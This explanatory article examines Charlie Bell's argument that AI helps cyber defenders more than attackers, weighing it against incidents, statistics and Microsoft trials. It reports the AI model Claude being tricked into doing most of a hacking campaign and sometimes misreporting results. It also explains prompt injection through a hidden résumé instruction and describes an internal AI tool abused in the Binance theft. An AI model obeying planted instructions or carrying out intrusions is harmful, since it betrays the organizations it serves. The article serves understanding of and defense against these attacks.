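# Charlie Bell on AI-powered cyberattacks and AI-driven cyber defense

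## Charlie Bell's role at Microsoft and the record of his statements

Charlie Bell is a software engineer and executive who ran Microsoft's security organization from 2021 until February 2026. In that job he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper, but that it will end up helping defenders more. He reasoned that defenders, especially big cloud companies, have more data because they can see whole computer systems and a great many attacks at once, while an attacker sees only the part of a system it has reached. He said that for years nobody could put all that data to use, and that AI now lets defenders do so.

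This is a claim about the offense–defense balance, a term from the study of war. In computer security it means how hard it is to attack systems compared with defending them, and which side a new technology helps more. The traditional view is that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to guard every way in and an intruder needs only one. Bell and his colleagues call this the asymmetry of the attacker. Bell described a typical case to investors in a talk transcribed in Microsoft's *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference* (2023). The attacker fools one of a company's thousands of employees with a fake email and takes over that person's account. The attacker then uses the account to reach someone with more access, and moves sideways through the company's network, email and applications.

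Defenders have the advantage of records. Every login, email or program starting up can leave a trace, which Microsoft calls a signal. Microsoft received more than 65 trillion signals a day in 2023, according to *A new world of security*, a post by its president, Brad Smith. That is about 8,000 a day for every person on Earth, so software has to sort through them first. It sends alerts to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to suspected problems. A SOC spends much of its day working out which alerts are false alarms. Knowing who the attackers are, what tools they use and what habits they have helps with this. People in the field call that knowledge threat intelligence, and they build it from signals and investigations of past break-ins.

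### From Amazon to Microsoft

Bell formed most of his view before he joined Microsoft. McLaughlin reported in *A Former Amazonian Hits Bumps in Push to Make Microsoft More Secure* that Bell had spent 23 years at Amazon, 15 of them at its cloud computing unit, Amazon Web Services. Bell told the Deutsche Bank audience that running a cloud had shown him customers' security problems getting worse with no end in sight. When Jeff Bezos said in early 2021 that he was stepping back, Bell thought he had time for one more big project and picked security.

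He considered doing it at Amazon. But as he explained in Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (December 2024), Amazon sold infrastructure, and much of the problem lies above that, in office software and in the systems that check who is logging in. Microsoft had those as well as a cloud. So Bell chose his employer to fit his argument, which is some evidence that he believed it. It also means the argument has been rather favorable to Microsoft from the start.

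At Microsoft, Bell merged the engineering teams that built Sentinel, which gathers signals from across a customer's systems, and Defender, which protects devices and email. The teams had reported to different bosses, and he wanted them to share data, research and threat intelligence. He took charge of Microsoft's own security as well as the security products it sold.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, reason and use software tools. Bell got an early look at GPT-4, one of the most important LLMs, at a dinner at Bill Gates's house, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, showed it to a small group of Microsoft executives. By Bell's account, Gates was astonished. In March 2023 Microsoft announced Security Copilot, an LLM-based assistant for security staff. It published the announcement under the name of Vasu Jakkal, a corporate vice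 president in security whose words are often confused with Bell's.

### What he said, and to whom

The argument first appears in reasonably full form in a 2022 Bloomberg interview, *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Looks to AI to Fight Hackers*. Bell said he wanted to "flip this asymmetry around". Attackers can come from any angle, he argued, but defenders can see all the angles and own the playing field. He imagined a soccer pitch 20 miles long with a goal barely bigger than the ball, and was still using that image two years later. In this interview, he mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning that looks for patterns, though he briefly expressed hope about large models. He also said the solution had to be AI because there would never be enough trained people.

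By August 2023 he could point to GPT-4, and he made the case twice that month. On August 8 he was a guest on *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, a podcast hosted by his Microsoft colleague Ann Johnson, in the episode The CyberWire published as *Microsoft EVP Charlie Bell on the Future of Security* (2023). He called the data asymmetry "a big half of the solution" and said AI was the other half, since it can work across specialties that human experts keep apart. On August 30 he told investors at the Deutsche Bank conference much the same, and said the result could finally be "an asymmetry of the defender". His interviewer, Brad Zelnick, raised the objection that attackers are using AI as well. Bell answered that they don't have the data, a claim on which much of his argument depends.

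Bell's tone changed when he wrote to his own engineers. On November 2, 2023, Microsoft (2023) published an internal memo that he had signed with Rajesh Jha and Scott Guthrie, who ran the company's office software and its cloud, respectively. The memo launched the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a program to make Microsoft's own products and systems more secure. It mostly covers practical engineering work, including safer default settings, stronger protection for the keys that sign users in, and a plan to halve the time it takes to deal with flaws in the cloud. It presents AI as a tool to help write software and respond to flaws, but does not claim that AI will give defenders the advantage. Brad Smith's post that day used grander language, promising an "AI-based cyber shield" for customers and countries.

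Two weeks later, Bell spoke to customers again at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, in a session Microsoft billed as "The Future of Security with AI". BizTech's *Microsoft Ignite 2023* (2023) reported that he listed the advantages he thought Microsoft had over attackers, starting with data and threat intelligence. Jakkal, not Bell, said on the same stage that AI would "turbocharge" security. Fast Company Middle East's *There’s an oncoming renaissance in cybersecurity as AI shifts the balance*, from that autumn, is also hers, although it opens with the asymmetry between attackers and defenders and sounds a lot like Bell.

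In 2024 Bell discussed breaches at Microsoft itself. Chinese state hackers had got into customers' email in 2023, and in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an attack by a Russian group it calls Midnight Blizzard. Bell cited both in the Microsoft post *Security above all else* when he expanded the SFI that May. At Ignite in November, he described the Midnight Blizzard attack as about as uncomfortable as it gets. According to Microsoft's *11192024 Ignite KEY01 Full Transcript* (2024), he explained that the company fought back with a map of its systems built by its in-house team of test attackers, and with AI tools that searched for exposed passwords and keys.

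A few weeks later, at the Barclays investor conference, he gave his most balanced account. He expected attackers to use LLMs "in all ways", including to carry out entire break-ins, but he still thought defenders would end up with the advantage because they know their own systems.

In November 2025, Bell took up a different worry in his last big essay, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025). It was about AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks through software with some independence. If a company gives an agent access to its email or payments, an attacker can slip the agent new instructions, so that it carries out the attacker's tasks as well as the company's. Bell proposed limiting what each agent can access, monitoring what it does and giving it a named owner. He presented AI as something that could strengthen or wreck a company's security depending on how the company manages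 it, a more conditional position than he had given investors in 2023. He hadn't dropped the older claim, however. On a podcast about the essay, HatchWorks' *Beware of Double Agents*, he said that people had managed to break every LLM so far, but also that defenders have a big advantage because they live with their systems every day.

On February 4, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that Hayete Gallot was coming from Google Cloud to take over security. Bell would move to a role in engineering quality and still report to Nadella. Nadella wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* that he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to be an engineer again rather than a manager. Bell does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI and security since.

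### The trillions

In 2023 Bell used estimates of the cost of cybercrime to show the scale of the problem. On the podcast in August he put the cost at $6 trillion a year, equivalent to the world's third-largest economy, and said he had seen estimates that it could exceed the whole US economy by 2030. Three weeks later he gave investors a figure of $10 trillion for 2025 and changed the date for overtaking the US economy to "the 2030s". He named no source either time.

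Bell's numbers probably come from Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm. VentureBeat's *Microsoft goes all in on gen AI with Security Copilot and* credits it with a projection of $10.5 trillion by 2025, and the firm had earlier forecast $6 trillion for 2021, so both numbers fit. They are forecasts rather than sums of recorded losses. Existing tallies are much smaller. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which totals the losses victims report to it, mostly in the United States, recorded about $12.5 billion for 2023, roughly one five-hundredth of $6 trillion.

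Some of that gap is real crime that the FBI never hears about, because many victims don't report it and most people live outside the United States. The big estimates also count losses such as lower productivity and damaged reputations. But these reasons are unlikely to explain a factor of 500. The safest conclusion is that cybercrime is a large and costly problem, and that nobody knows its worldwide cost to within even a factor of ten.

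The comparison with the US economy is shakier still. The forecast has losses growing about 15% a year, from $6 trillion in 2021 to $10.5 trillion in 2025. The US economy was around $30 trillion in 2025 and is still growing, so at that rate losses would overtake it in the mid-2030s. Bell's statement to investors is therefore a fair extrapolation from the forecast, but the podcast version is not, because it would require losses to triple in five years even if the US economy did not grow.

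The looseness of this statistic matters more than it normally would because Bell tied his own success to it. When Zelnick asked how investors would know in five years whether he had succeeded, Bell mentioned revenue first, then said the big sign would be a bend in the curve, for instance if 2025 came and the $10 trillion loss hadn't happened. But the curve is a forecast, and there is no worldwide count of actual losses to compare it with, so although 2025 has passed, there is no good way to tell whether the curve bent.

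### Speaking for a business

At the Deutsche Bank conference, Bell told investors that the losses' growing drag on the world economy "is the signal of demand" for security products. Microsoft's security revenue had passed $20 billion a year, and Zelnick put its growth at more than 30%, compared with somewhere in the teens for the overall market. Bell also said that Security Copilot would have to be a separate, important business because it was expensive to run.

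Most of his statements on AI come from settings like this one, where he was speaking to investors, customers or a colleague. His theory that the side with the most data wins implies that customers should buy from the company with the most data, and he said more than once that this was Microsoft. He also said Microsoft couldn't do it alone and would have to share data with other security firms. Still, he had a commercial reason to believe his theory, and few of his interviewers had much reason to challenge it.

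Bloomberg's interviewer did challenge Bell in 2022, telling him that some customers were annoyed that Microsoft writes software with security flaws and then charges them for other software to deal with them. Bell replied that there will always be vulnerabilities because so many people are trying to turn everything Microsoft makes into a weapon. He then compared the critics to spectators booing a gladiator and invited them to take the sword and shield and fight the lion themselves.

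That doesn't address the customers' complaint. They objected to paying extra because of the software's flaws, but they weren't asking for flawless software. He came closer to addressing the complaint a year later, when he told investors that basic protection should come free with the product and that customers with special needs would pay for more, the way some drivers buy snow tires. Microsoft decides which protection counts as basic, and critics dispute where it draws the line.

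Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, thinks Bell could change little for most of his tenure. His *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (2026) cites McLaughlin's reporting that long-serving managers resisted Bell's efforts to speed up the response to vulnerabilities. Uren says Microsoft took security seriously only after April 2024, when a US government review board blamed the Chinese break-in on a "cascade of security failures". The Trump administration has since disbanded the board. Uren thinks Gallot's appointment ended this period of serious attention to security, and he fears that Microsoft now cares more about selling security products than about making its products secure.

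Uren's evidence is mostly the wording of Nadella's message, which focuses on Gallot's record in building and selling products and on customer growth. That wording is suggestive, but Nadella also called security a core priority and the work "mission critical", so Uren overstates his case when he says the message contains nothing about the importance of security itself. Uren doesn't criticize Bell, whom he credits with a great reputation and good intentions. He doubts whether Microsoft, which holds all those signals, will keep putting its customers' safety ahead of its sales when no government is pressing it to.

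## How Bell says AI helps attackers, and what attacks have shown

Bell has said that AI helps attackers as well as defenders. At the Barclays conference in December 2024, he predicted cheaper deception and largely automated break-ins, and said defenders often fail to patch published flaws before attackers exploit them. A year later he warned at length that attackers could turn a company's own AI agents against it. Events have mostly proved him right, although AI played a smaller part in some of the best-known cases than it first appears.

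### Deception

Bell's best illustration is an AI imitation of himself. In Microsoft's transcript of the Barclays talk, he says the company's sales leader recorded a quick video call with him, trained an AI model on it and showed the result on stage at a sales meeting. The fake Bell praised the sales leader's work, then asked him to click on a link. Bell, who was waiting to go on stage, had not seen it before and found it very disturbing.

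Bell expected criminals to fake voices and video in many ways. One such case had already occurred early in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues.

Bell said attackers were already using LLMs for targeted phishing. Phishing means sending fake messages that get people to click on a link or give up a password. Criminals used to have to choose between sending the same clumsy message to a million people, which cost little but fooled few, and researching one person to write something convincing, which took hours of skilled work. An LLM can do the research and the writing for almost nothing, so criminals can now send a million convincing messages.

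Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports a click rate of 54% for phishing that uses AI and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. It calls this a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, so the increase is 350%. Microsoft says "we are seeing" these rates but gives no sample or method. The rates are identical to those in a trial that Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues published in late 2024, which is probably their source.

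Heiding's team sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups. Of the people who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help, 56% for AI emails that a person had checked, and 54% for emails by human experts. So the large increase came from tailoring the email to its reader, and AI was no more persuasive than a skilled person, though it lowered the cost. The groups averaged about 25 people, so 12% means about three clicks, and the true rates could be quite different.

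This fits what Bell said, which was only that LLMs make convincing emails easy to produce. It doesn't show that real criminals now succeed 4.5 times as often, because many of them were already tailoring their emails and a click is only the first step in an attack. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) says multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, still blocks over 99% of unauthorized access attempts. It also attributes 28% of the breaches Microsoft's responders investigated to phishing or other ways of fooling people, but it doesn't separate out those that used AI.

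Criminals could also run phishing on an industrial scale without needing AI. A subscription service called Tycoon2FA sat between victims and the real login page and stole the proof that they had logged in, which defeats many kinds of multifactor authentication. Microsoft linked it to nearly 100,000 compromised organizations since 2023, and at its peak it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. In March 2026 Microsoft and Europol seized 330 of its web domains, and several kinds of phishing declined in the following months. Then, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), email phishing rose sharply at the end of September. Because one criminal service can change the totals this much, the effect of AI on them is hard to see.

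### Automated break-ins

Bell's second, bolder prediction concerned how attackers move through a network once they get in. They usually have to find their way around by hand, using whatever they come across. In an example Bell gave investors, an intruder finds an account with special privileges and notices that it can get into a development account, where programmers build and test software. An application there has a privilege that somebody has also left switched on in production, the live system that customers depend on, so the intruder moves there.

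None of these steps requires a brilliant new trick. The intruder has to look around, notice a connection and try it, over and over, and that takes skilled people a lot of time. It limits how many victims a group can handle at once. Bell said that LLMs were getting good enough at reasoning to do this work automatically, and that companies were already selling security tests that worked this way. (His remedy was to remove such paths before an intruder finds them.)

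Less than a year later, in November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Claude looked for weaknesses, collected passwords, tested where they worked and picked out the accounts with the most privileges, which is very close to Bell's example. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

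People still chose the targets and built the software that kept Claude on task. They tricked Claude into helping by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. They also made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from looking around to breaking in. They had to check Claude's work too, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. But if the estimate is roughly right, a small team could do what used to take a much larger one.

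It is less clear how typical this was. Microsoft had written a month earlier that attackers were using AI to automate their movement through networks, and that AI-powered agents could now adapt their tactics in real time. But in March 2026 Microsoft said that a person was typically still running the attack, with AI helping to do research, write malicious software and sort through stolen data. By October, Microsoft (2026) was reporting in its latest *Digital Defense Report* that AI agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". So Bell was right about the direction of change, but two years after his talk Microsoft was still describing the start of it.

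Bell's claim about attackers' speed is less reliable. On Ann Johnson's podcast in August 2023, he said that attackers were moving "with the speed of machines" and needed an average of one hour and 17 minutes to reach their goal, according to The CyberWire's transcript. He said "I think" three times while giving the number. Microsoft published the closest figures in 2022. The median time was one hour and 12 minutes for an attacker to access a person's private data after a successful phishing email, and one hour and 42 minutes for an attacker who had taken over a device to start moving through the company's network.

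Neither figure matches Bell's, and both are medians, not averages. The second also measures the time to an early step in the attack, not to the goal. Bell was probably half-remembering one of these or a similar number from another company. The error is small, but both of Microsoft's figures are from before ChatGPT came out, when people using ordinary scripts were already that fast, so neither is evidence of what LLMs did for attackers.

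Attackers have sped up since. CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, measures how long intruders take to get from the first machine they compromise to another. Its average fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 48 minutes in 2024. AI may have contributed, but so did the trade in stolen passwords, which lets attackers log in without breaking anything. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of the latest *Digital Defense Report*, says AI has cut "portions" of an attack from days to seconds. The whole attack can still take days if it has to wait for a person to approve the next step.

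### The race to patch

When a software maker finds a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens security, it usually publishes a fix and a warning. The warning gets a number in a public catalog called CVE. Bell told the Barclays audience that attackers read the catalog too. He called the result a "foot race" between customers installing the fix and attackers building an exploit, a working way to use the flaw.

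Bell argued that cloud providers win this race and that companies running their own servers often lose it. A cloud provider can fix its systems within hours, even before it tells anyone about the flaw. Companies with their own servers may take months, and some can't install the fix at all because their hardware is too old to run the new version. His example was Hafnium, a Chinese group that used a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software to attack customers who ran the software on their own servers.

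Bell didn't mention AI in this part of the talk, but AI makes the race to patch flaws harder in two ways. It helps people find more flaws, so there are more to patch. Microsoft counted nearly 40,000 new CVE entries in the first half of 2026. AI also helps attackers turn a published flaw into an exploit, which used to take an expert days or weeks. Attackers were getting faster even before LLMs were much use for this. Google's Mandiant unit found that they took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but five days in 2023.

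The biggest test so far came in October 2026 and involved PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they couldn't see how to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the maintainers had known. In 2026, researchers at the company Calif, working with AI, built working exploits. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that they were taking part in an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts.

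Software projects have long lists of bugs that someone once judged too hard to exploit. Many of those judgments were based on how much skilled work an exploit would take, and AI has greatly reduced that work. A bug that was safe to ignore in 2024 may not be safe to ignore now.

Calif reported the flaws in August. Defenders secretly gave fixes to the biggest web hosts first and planned to publish them on October 21. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that word got out one day early, and many sites went offline as a precaution. Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, before the leak and four days before the planned release.

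Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that, since Calif had its exploits about two months before the first known attack. But the defenders' lead was not very long, because somebody else either stole the details or worked them out independently before there was a public fix. Whittaker considers both possible.

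What happened next mostly supports Bell. The big hosts were ready, but everyone else struggled. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Attackers began trying the flaws on a large scale soon after the release, but Whittaker saw no initial wave of mass break-ins, though he admits he had expected one. Some attacks did serious damage. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had broken into 24 firewalls in four countries. Firewalls guard the edge of a network, and their owners may not know that the devices contain PHP.

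By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It probably hadn't. So little happened partly because the big hosts had a head start and partly because the flaws were hard to exploit, even for people who knew about them. Whittaker calls that luck, and he expects many servers to stay unpatched for some time. PHP's maintainers also get more bug reports than before but have about the same number of contributors, so finding flaws faster doesn't mean they get fixed faster.

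Bell's argument for the cloud has two weaknesses. Cloud providers patch the services they run themselves, but a customer who rents a bare cloud server and installs PHP on it usually has to patch it, as they would on their own hardware. Fast patching also helps only once somebody knows there is a problem, and until then a flaw in a big cloud can expose many customers at once. Bell told investors that Microsoft had patched the flaw behind the 2023 Chinese break-in within hours. But the US review board found that the intruders had been in some customers' mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it was the State Department, a customer, that noticed them.

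In Microsoft's SFI memo, Bell promised his engineers that the company would halve the time it takes to deal with cloud flaws. The memo gives no starting figure or deadline, so outsiders would find it difficult to hold the company to that promise.

### Agents that work for the attacker

Bell raised his fourth worry on the 2023 podcast, where he pointed out that people control an LLM by writing to it in ordinary language, so anyone who can slip words into the conversation can manipulate it. He said that AI agents would make this much more serious. In his 2025 essay on "double agents", he explained the danger with an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that has permission to do something and gets tricked into doing it for someone who lacks that permission.

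Ordinary programs can usually keep their instructions separate from the data they work on. An LLM receives both as text and can confuse the two. Microsoft gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling the AI to favor that candidate. The harm is small if the AI only writes summaries, but if it can also send email or move money, whoever writes the hidden line can use it to make the AI do those things.

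Bell's remedy has two parts, "containment" and "alignment", terms he credits to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Containment means never trusting an agent. The company gives it only the access its job requires, a rule known as least privilege, and monitors everything it does. According to Microsoft's text of the essay, an agent that the company can't monitor doesn't run. Alignment here means using models and instructions that resist attempts to divert the agent from its purpose. Besides a named owner, Bell wanted every agent to have an ID and a written description of its job, so that no forgotten agent keeps running with access nobody remembers granting.

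Containment is a stronger defense than alignment. Bell said people had broken every LLM so far, and if they can keep doing so, a company can't count on alignment to stop a determined attacker. Containment still works after an attacker has fooled the model, because the agent can't hand over access it doesn't have. But people want agents because they can reach a lot of systems, so each limit makes an agent less useful as well as safer. The essay mentions a product Microsoft sells for giving agents IDs, but a company using it still has to decide how much access is too much.

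In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Binance, the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the thieves had been able to access engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's digital wallets. Withdrawals then continued for nearly four hours. Binance later rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

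This looks like the double agent that Bell had warned about eleven months earlier. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert similarly says the company's own AI tools became part of the attack. The rest of the theft relied on fake recruiters and tampered downloads, which are old North Korean methods that don't require AI.

Whether Bell's remedies would have stopped the theft depends on how the thieves used the tool. If they planted instructions that it treated as legitimate, it was a confused deputy in the strict sense, and a model more resistant to such instructions might have helped. If they simply logged in as an engineer and made requests, the tool was working as intended, but for the wrong person, and better alignment would have made little difference. Least privilege would have helped in both cases by denying the tool access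 to anything that led to the wallets. Monitoring might have helped too, but the thieves had already gone unnoticed on engineers' computers for months, so Binance's monitoring problem extended beyond its AI.

The theft is also a problem for Bell's larger theory, which relies on defenders knowing their systems better than intruders do. An AI tool that can search a company's systems and answer questions about them puts much of that knowledge in one place. An intruder who gains access to the tool can avoid much of the work of learning how the systems are set up.

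## Why Bell expects data and AI tools to favor defenders

The Binance theft showed that an AI tool with wide access to a company's systems can help an intruder. Bell expects tools like this to help the company more. He explained why in pieces, to different audiences, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. Both sides have AI. Attackers "have access to the technology", he says in Microsoft's transcript of the Barclays talk.
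2. Defenders can see their whole system. Attackers "only get to see the surface" and whatever they have broken into so far, as he put it on the podcast that The CyberWire published.
3. A cloud provider sees many customers' systems, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. Bell said Microsoft sees "more attacks than anyone else".
4. Defenders couldn't use most of this data, because security experts specialize in email, networks, logins and so on, and "nobody can really understand all of it".
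5. AI "doesn't have silos". It can work across all those specialties, and do it at "machine speed".
6. So the advantage passes to the defender. "I think we now finally have an advantage with AI", he told the Deutsche Bank audience, according to Microsoft.

Suppose an employee gets an odd email, logs in from a new city ten minutes later, and then starts a program she has never used. An email specialist sees one odd email, and a login specialist sees someone who may be traveling. Neither has much reason to worry, but anyone who saw all three events together would suspect a break-in. Bell likes to quote his colleague John Lambert, who says that defenders think in lists while attackers think in graphs, meaning maps of how everything connects.

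Having more data gives defenders the advantage Bell expects only if the data reveals something attackers can't easily find out, and if AI can extract it in time to matter.

### What the trillions count

Microsoft usually measures its data by the number of signals it processes each day. Bell put that number at 65 trillion in 2023. It was 78 trillion in 2024, according to Windows Report's *In the latest Digital Defense Report, Microsoft says it sees 78 trillion*, and more than 100 trillion in 2025. Microsoft (2026) now puts it above 165 trillion, about two and a half times the 2023 figure.

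Nearly all of these signals record the normal activity of people and programs. The count rises when Microsoft gains customers, sells more products to existing ones, or sets its software to record more, so it doesn't measure attacks. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the signal count rose by about 65%, but the number of new malicious files Microsoft blocked each day rose only from 4.5 million to 4.7 million. Its daily count of identity risk detections, which are signs that someone may have taken over an account, fell from 38 million to 31 million.

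People do confuse the number of signals Microsoft processes with the number of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* took the 2025 count to suggest "a dramatic escalation in AI-driven attacks", but the count can also rise because Microsoft is monitoring more activity.

The count gives some idea of how much Microsoft can see, but it can't show whether anyone looked at the right record in time. Bell made a similar point when he told investors that all the data in the world doesn't matter if you can't act on it, and Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) makes the same point in a heading.

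### Why defenders need to know what normal looks like

Bell thinks the boring signals are a large part of the advantage. At the Barclays conference, he described people trying to use LLMs to detect phishing and finding that the models flagged too many innocent emails. He said this was because nearly all the examples on the internet are of phishing, so the models had learned what bad emails look like but not what good ones look like. Microsoft has plenty of examples of both, so it knows "what good behavior looks like" as well as what attacks look like.

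A small change in a filter's false-alarm rate can greatly change the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, of which 1,000 are phishing, and its filter catches 990 (99%) of them. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent emails, it produces 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alerts are then correct, and the SOC spends most of its time on false alarms. If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it gets 999 false alarms, and about 50% of the alerts are correct.

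The filter catches the same number of phishing emails in the second case, but the SOC has 1,989 alerts to check instead of 10,980. A perfect catch rate would have found only ten more phishing emails, though one of those could still be the one that lets an attacker in. Microsoft says it screened about 5 billion emails a day in 2025, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean about five million false alarms daily.

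Bell gave no measurements showing that good examples fix the problem, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. They will help less against an intruder who behaves much like an employee, for instance by logging in with a stolen password during office hours and reading email.

### From a question to an answer

Security Copilot was supposed to let people use all this data. An analyst might ask it, in plain English, whether anyone else received the email that fooled a colleague. The LLM works out what information is needed, such as who received the message, who clicked and what happened in their accounts next. It then writes queries in KQL, the language analysts use to search Microsoft's security records, and the system runs them. The LLM goes through the results and may run further queries, perhaps for logins from unfamiliar places. Finally, it writes an answer and suggests what to do,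 such as resetting two people's passwords.

Before Copilot, an analyst had to know KQL and which records to search. Microsoft (2023) advertised that people could now ask a question instead. Bell told investors that this required specially trained models and separate components for querying data, in addition to an LLM.

He also said that Microsoft had to keep each customer's data away from other customers. This reduces the benefit of seeing so many systems. An analyst at one company can't ask Copilot to search another company's records, so the analyst can learn from other customers only indirectly, through threat intelligence or better detection software. This is still useful, but probably slower and less detailed than Bell's description suggests.

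### How much the tools help

Microsoft's own researchers have run most of the trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design. The researchers gave outsiders access to a test copy of Microsoft's Defender software and asked them to summarize an incident, analyze a suspicious script, write a report and decide how to respond. A randomly chosen half of the participants had Copilot.

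The largest reported gains were among 149 security novices hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. Microsoft (2024) reports that those with Copilot were 44% more accurate on multiple-choice questions and, at the same level of accuracy, 26% faster. They believed Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the experiment suggests it saved about five. This is a good reason to ignore the other statistics Microsoft advertised from the trial, such as the 86% who said Copilot made them more productive.

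Experienced analysts gained less. They were 7% more accurate and 22% faster, according to Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO*. A third trial tested IT administrators, who manage a company's accounts and devices. Copilot made them about 35% more accurate and cut their time by about 30%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024).

So the tool seems to help the least knowledgeable people most. That fits Bell's comment on the 2023 podcast that the first task for AI was to make up for about 3.5 million unfilled security jobs. It fits less well with the idea that AI can detect what no expert can, because then experts should have gained a lot too.

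Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied live SOCs, where work is less tidy than tasks in a test environment. They measured how the time companies took to resolve security incidents changed after adopting Copilot, and compared this with the change at a control group of companies. Three months after adoption, the average time was about 30% lower than the control group's results would predict.

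The study did not randomly assign companies to adopt Copilot, a weakness that Bono and colleagues acknowledge. A company that buys it may also be hiring analysts or reorganizing its SOC, which would speed up its work too. A SOC can also resolve an incident quickly by handling it incorrectly.

These results come from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker. Microsoft has since tested AI agents that do more of the work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied analysts sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They spent 53% more time on the malicious emails because the agent moved those up the queue.

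Bono also found that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's label when it marked an email as malicious. That is reassuring, but accepting a harmless label is more dangerous, because nobody looks at the email again. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a separate trial with 162 administrators, in which an agent made them 48% more accurate and 43% faster at managing the rules for who can log in to what.

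There is less evidence from outside Microsoft, but it points the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, ran a trial with 148 analysts in 2025. Those with an AI agent finished their investigations 45 to 61% faster and were more accurate. The company that makes the agent sponsored the trial, so it was not independent of the industry.

All this is decent evidence that AI helps defenders do their jobs, but weak evidence for Bell's argument as a whole. The trials compared defenders who had AI with defenders who didn't, whereas Bell's argument is about defenders with AI facing attackers with AI. No trial gave one group more data than another, so none measured how much extra data helps.

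### Can AI find the answer in the records?

ExCyTIn-Bench, a test that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, comes closer to what Bell had in mind. The researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and saved the records in 57 tables. They used software to generate 589 questions that an investigator might ask, such as which account the intruder used after taking over a particular laptop. To answer, an AI model has to query the tables and follow the evidence from one to the next. It gets partial credit if it finds some of the steps but not the answer.

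The best model scored about 37% in the original tests. By October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 56%, and today's models would probably do much better. Bell said in 2023 that AI would let defenders harness everything they see, but the best models were still bad at this two years later. CyberSOCEval, a 2025 test by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, produced similar results. Extra reasoning helped the models less in analyzing malicious software and threat reports than it had in mathematics and coding.

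Another result is better evidence that the data itself helps. In July 2026 Microsoft introduced a small security model trained on its own records of exploits and fixes, which attackers don't have. Microsoft uses the model in MDASH, a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in software. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that the new version of MDASH scored about 96% on CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks that require an AI to reproduce known vulnerabilities. An earlier version scored 88% and cost about twice as much to run. Microsoft put Anthropic's Mythos at 84%.

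It is hard to know how much of this came from the data. Microsoft may also have improved the rest of MDASH, and an OpenAI model still does the hardest tenth of the work. The comparison with Mythos is also between a whole system and a single model. Still, a small model does 90% of the work at this level, which suggests that private records have some value.

### Perception and the speed of approval

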